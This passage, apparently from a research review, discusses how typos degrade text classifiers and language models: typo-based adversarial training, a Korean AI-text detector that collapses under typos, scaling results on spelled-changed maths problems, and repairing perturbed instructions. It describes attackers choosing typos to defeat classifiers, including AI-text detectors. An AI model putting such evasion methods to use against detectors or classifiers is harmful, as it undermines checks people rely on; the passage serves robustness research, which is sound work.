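| Noise only | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Typos and noise | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Adding typos to the training data improved accuracy by four to six points on mistyped texts, with almost no loss on unaltered ones. Noise alone had almost no effect, probably because a typo that splits a word into new tokens changes the input much more than the noise does.

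The same large movement makes the gradient estimate unreliable, and Cohen and colleagues don't check the chosen typo by computing its exact loss. They do compute exact losses in a separate method for text generation, because they expect paraphrases to be too far from the original for the gradient to be useful. That argument also seems to apply to typos that break up a word. The experiment has no version trained on randomly chosen typos, so the gradient may contribute little to the gain.

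A classifier may lose accuracy under typos because it treats them as evidence for one class, even if it can still read the misspelled words. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on separating Korean essays written by people from those written by language models. Accuracy fell almost to chance once the typo rate passed 3%, but the test added typos only to the machine-written essays. If people make more typos than language models do, typos are evidence of a human author, and the classifier may have learned to use them.

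Evidence on larger models comes mainly from other tasks, and it is mixed on whether size helps. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that both small and large models among the 18 it tested lost accuracy, and that putting more worked examples in the prompt didn't help. In *FLUKE* (2025), the failure rate on school mathematics problems after spelling changes fell from 10% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 2% with 70 billion, then stayed at 2% with 405 billion.

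Typos can also occur in the instruction that tells a prompted classifier what to do. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that asking the model to repair such an instruction over several passes prevented a considerable part of the loss in accuracy, even without further training. An instruction is easier to protect than the text being classified, because the developer usually writes the instruction and can correct it once, while an attacker can choose new typos for every text.
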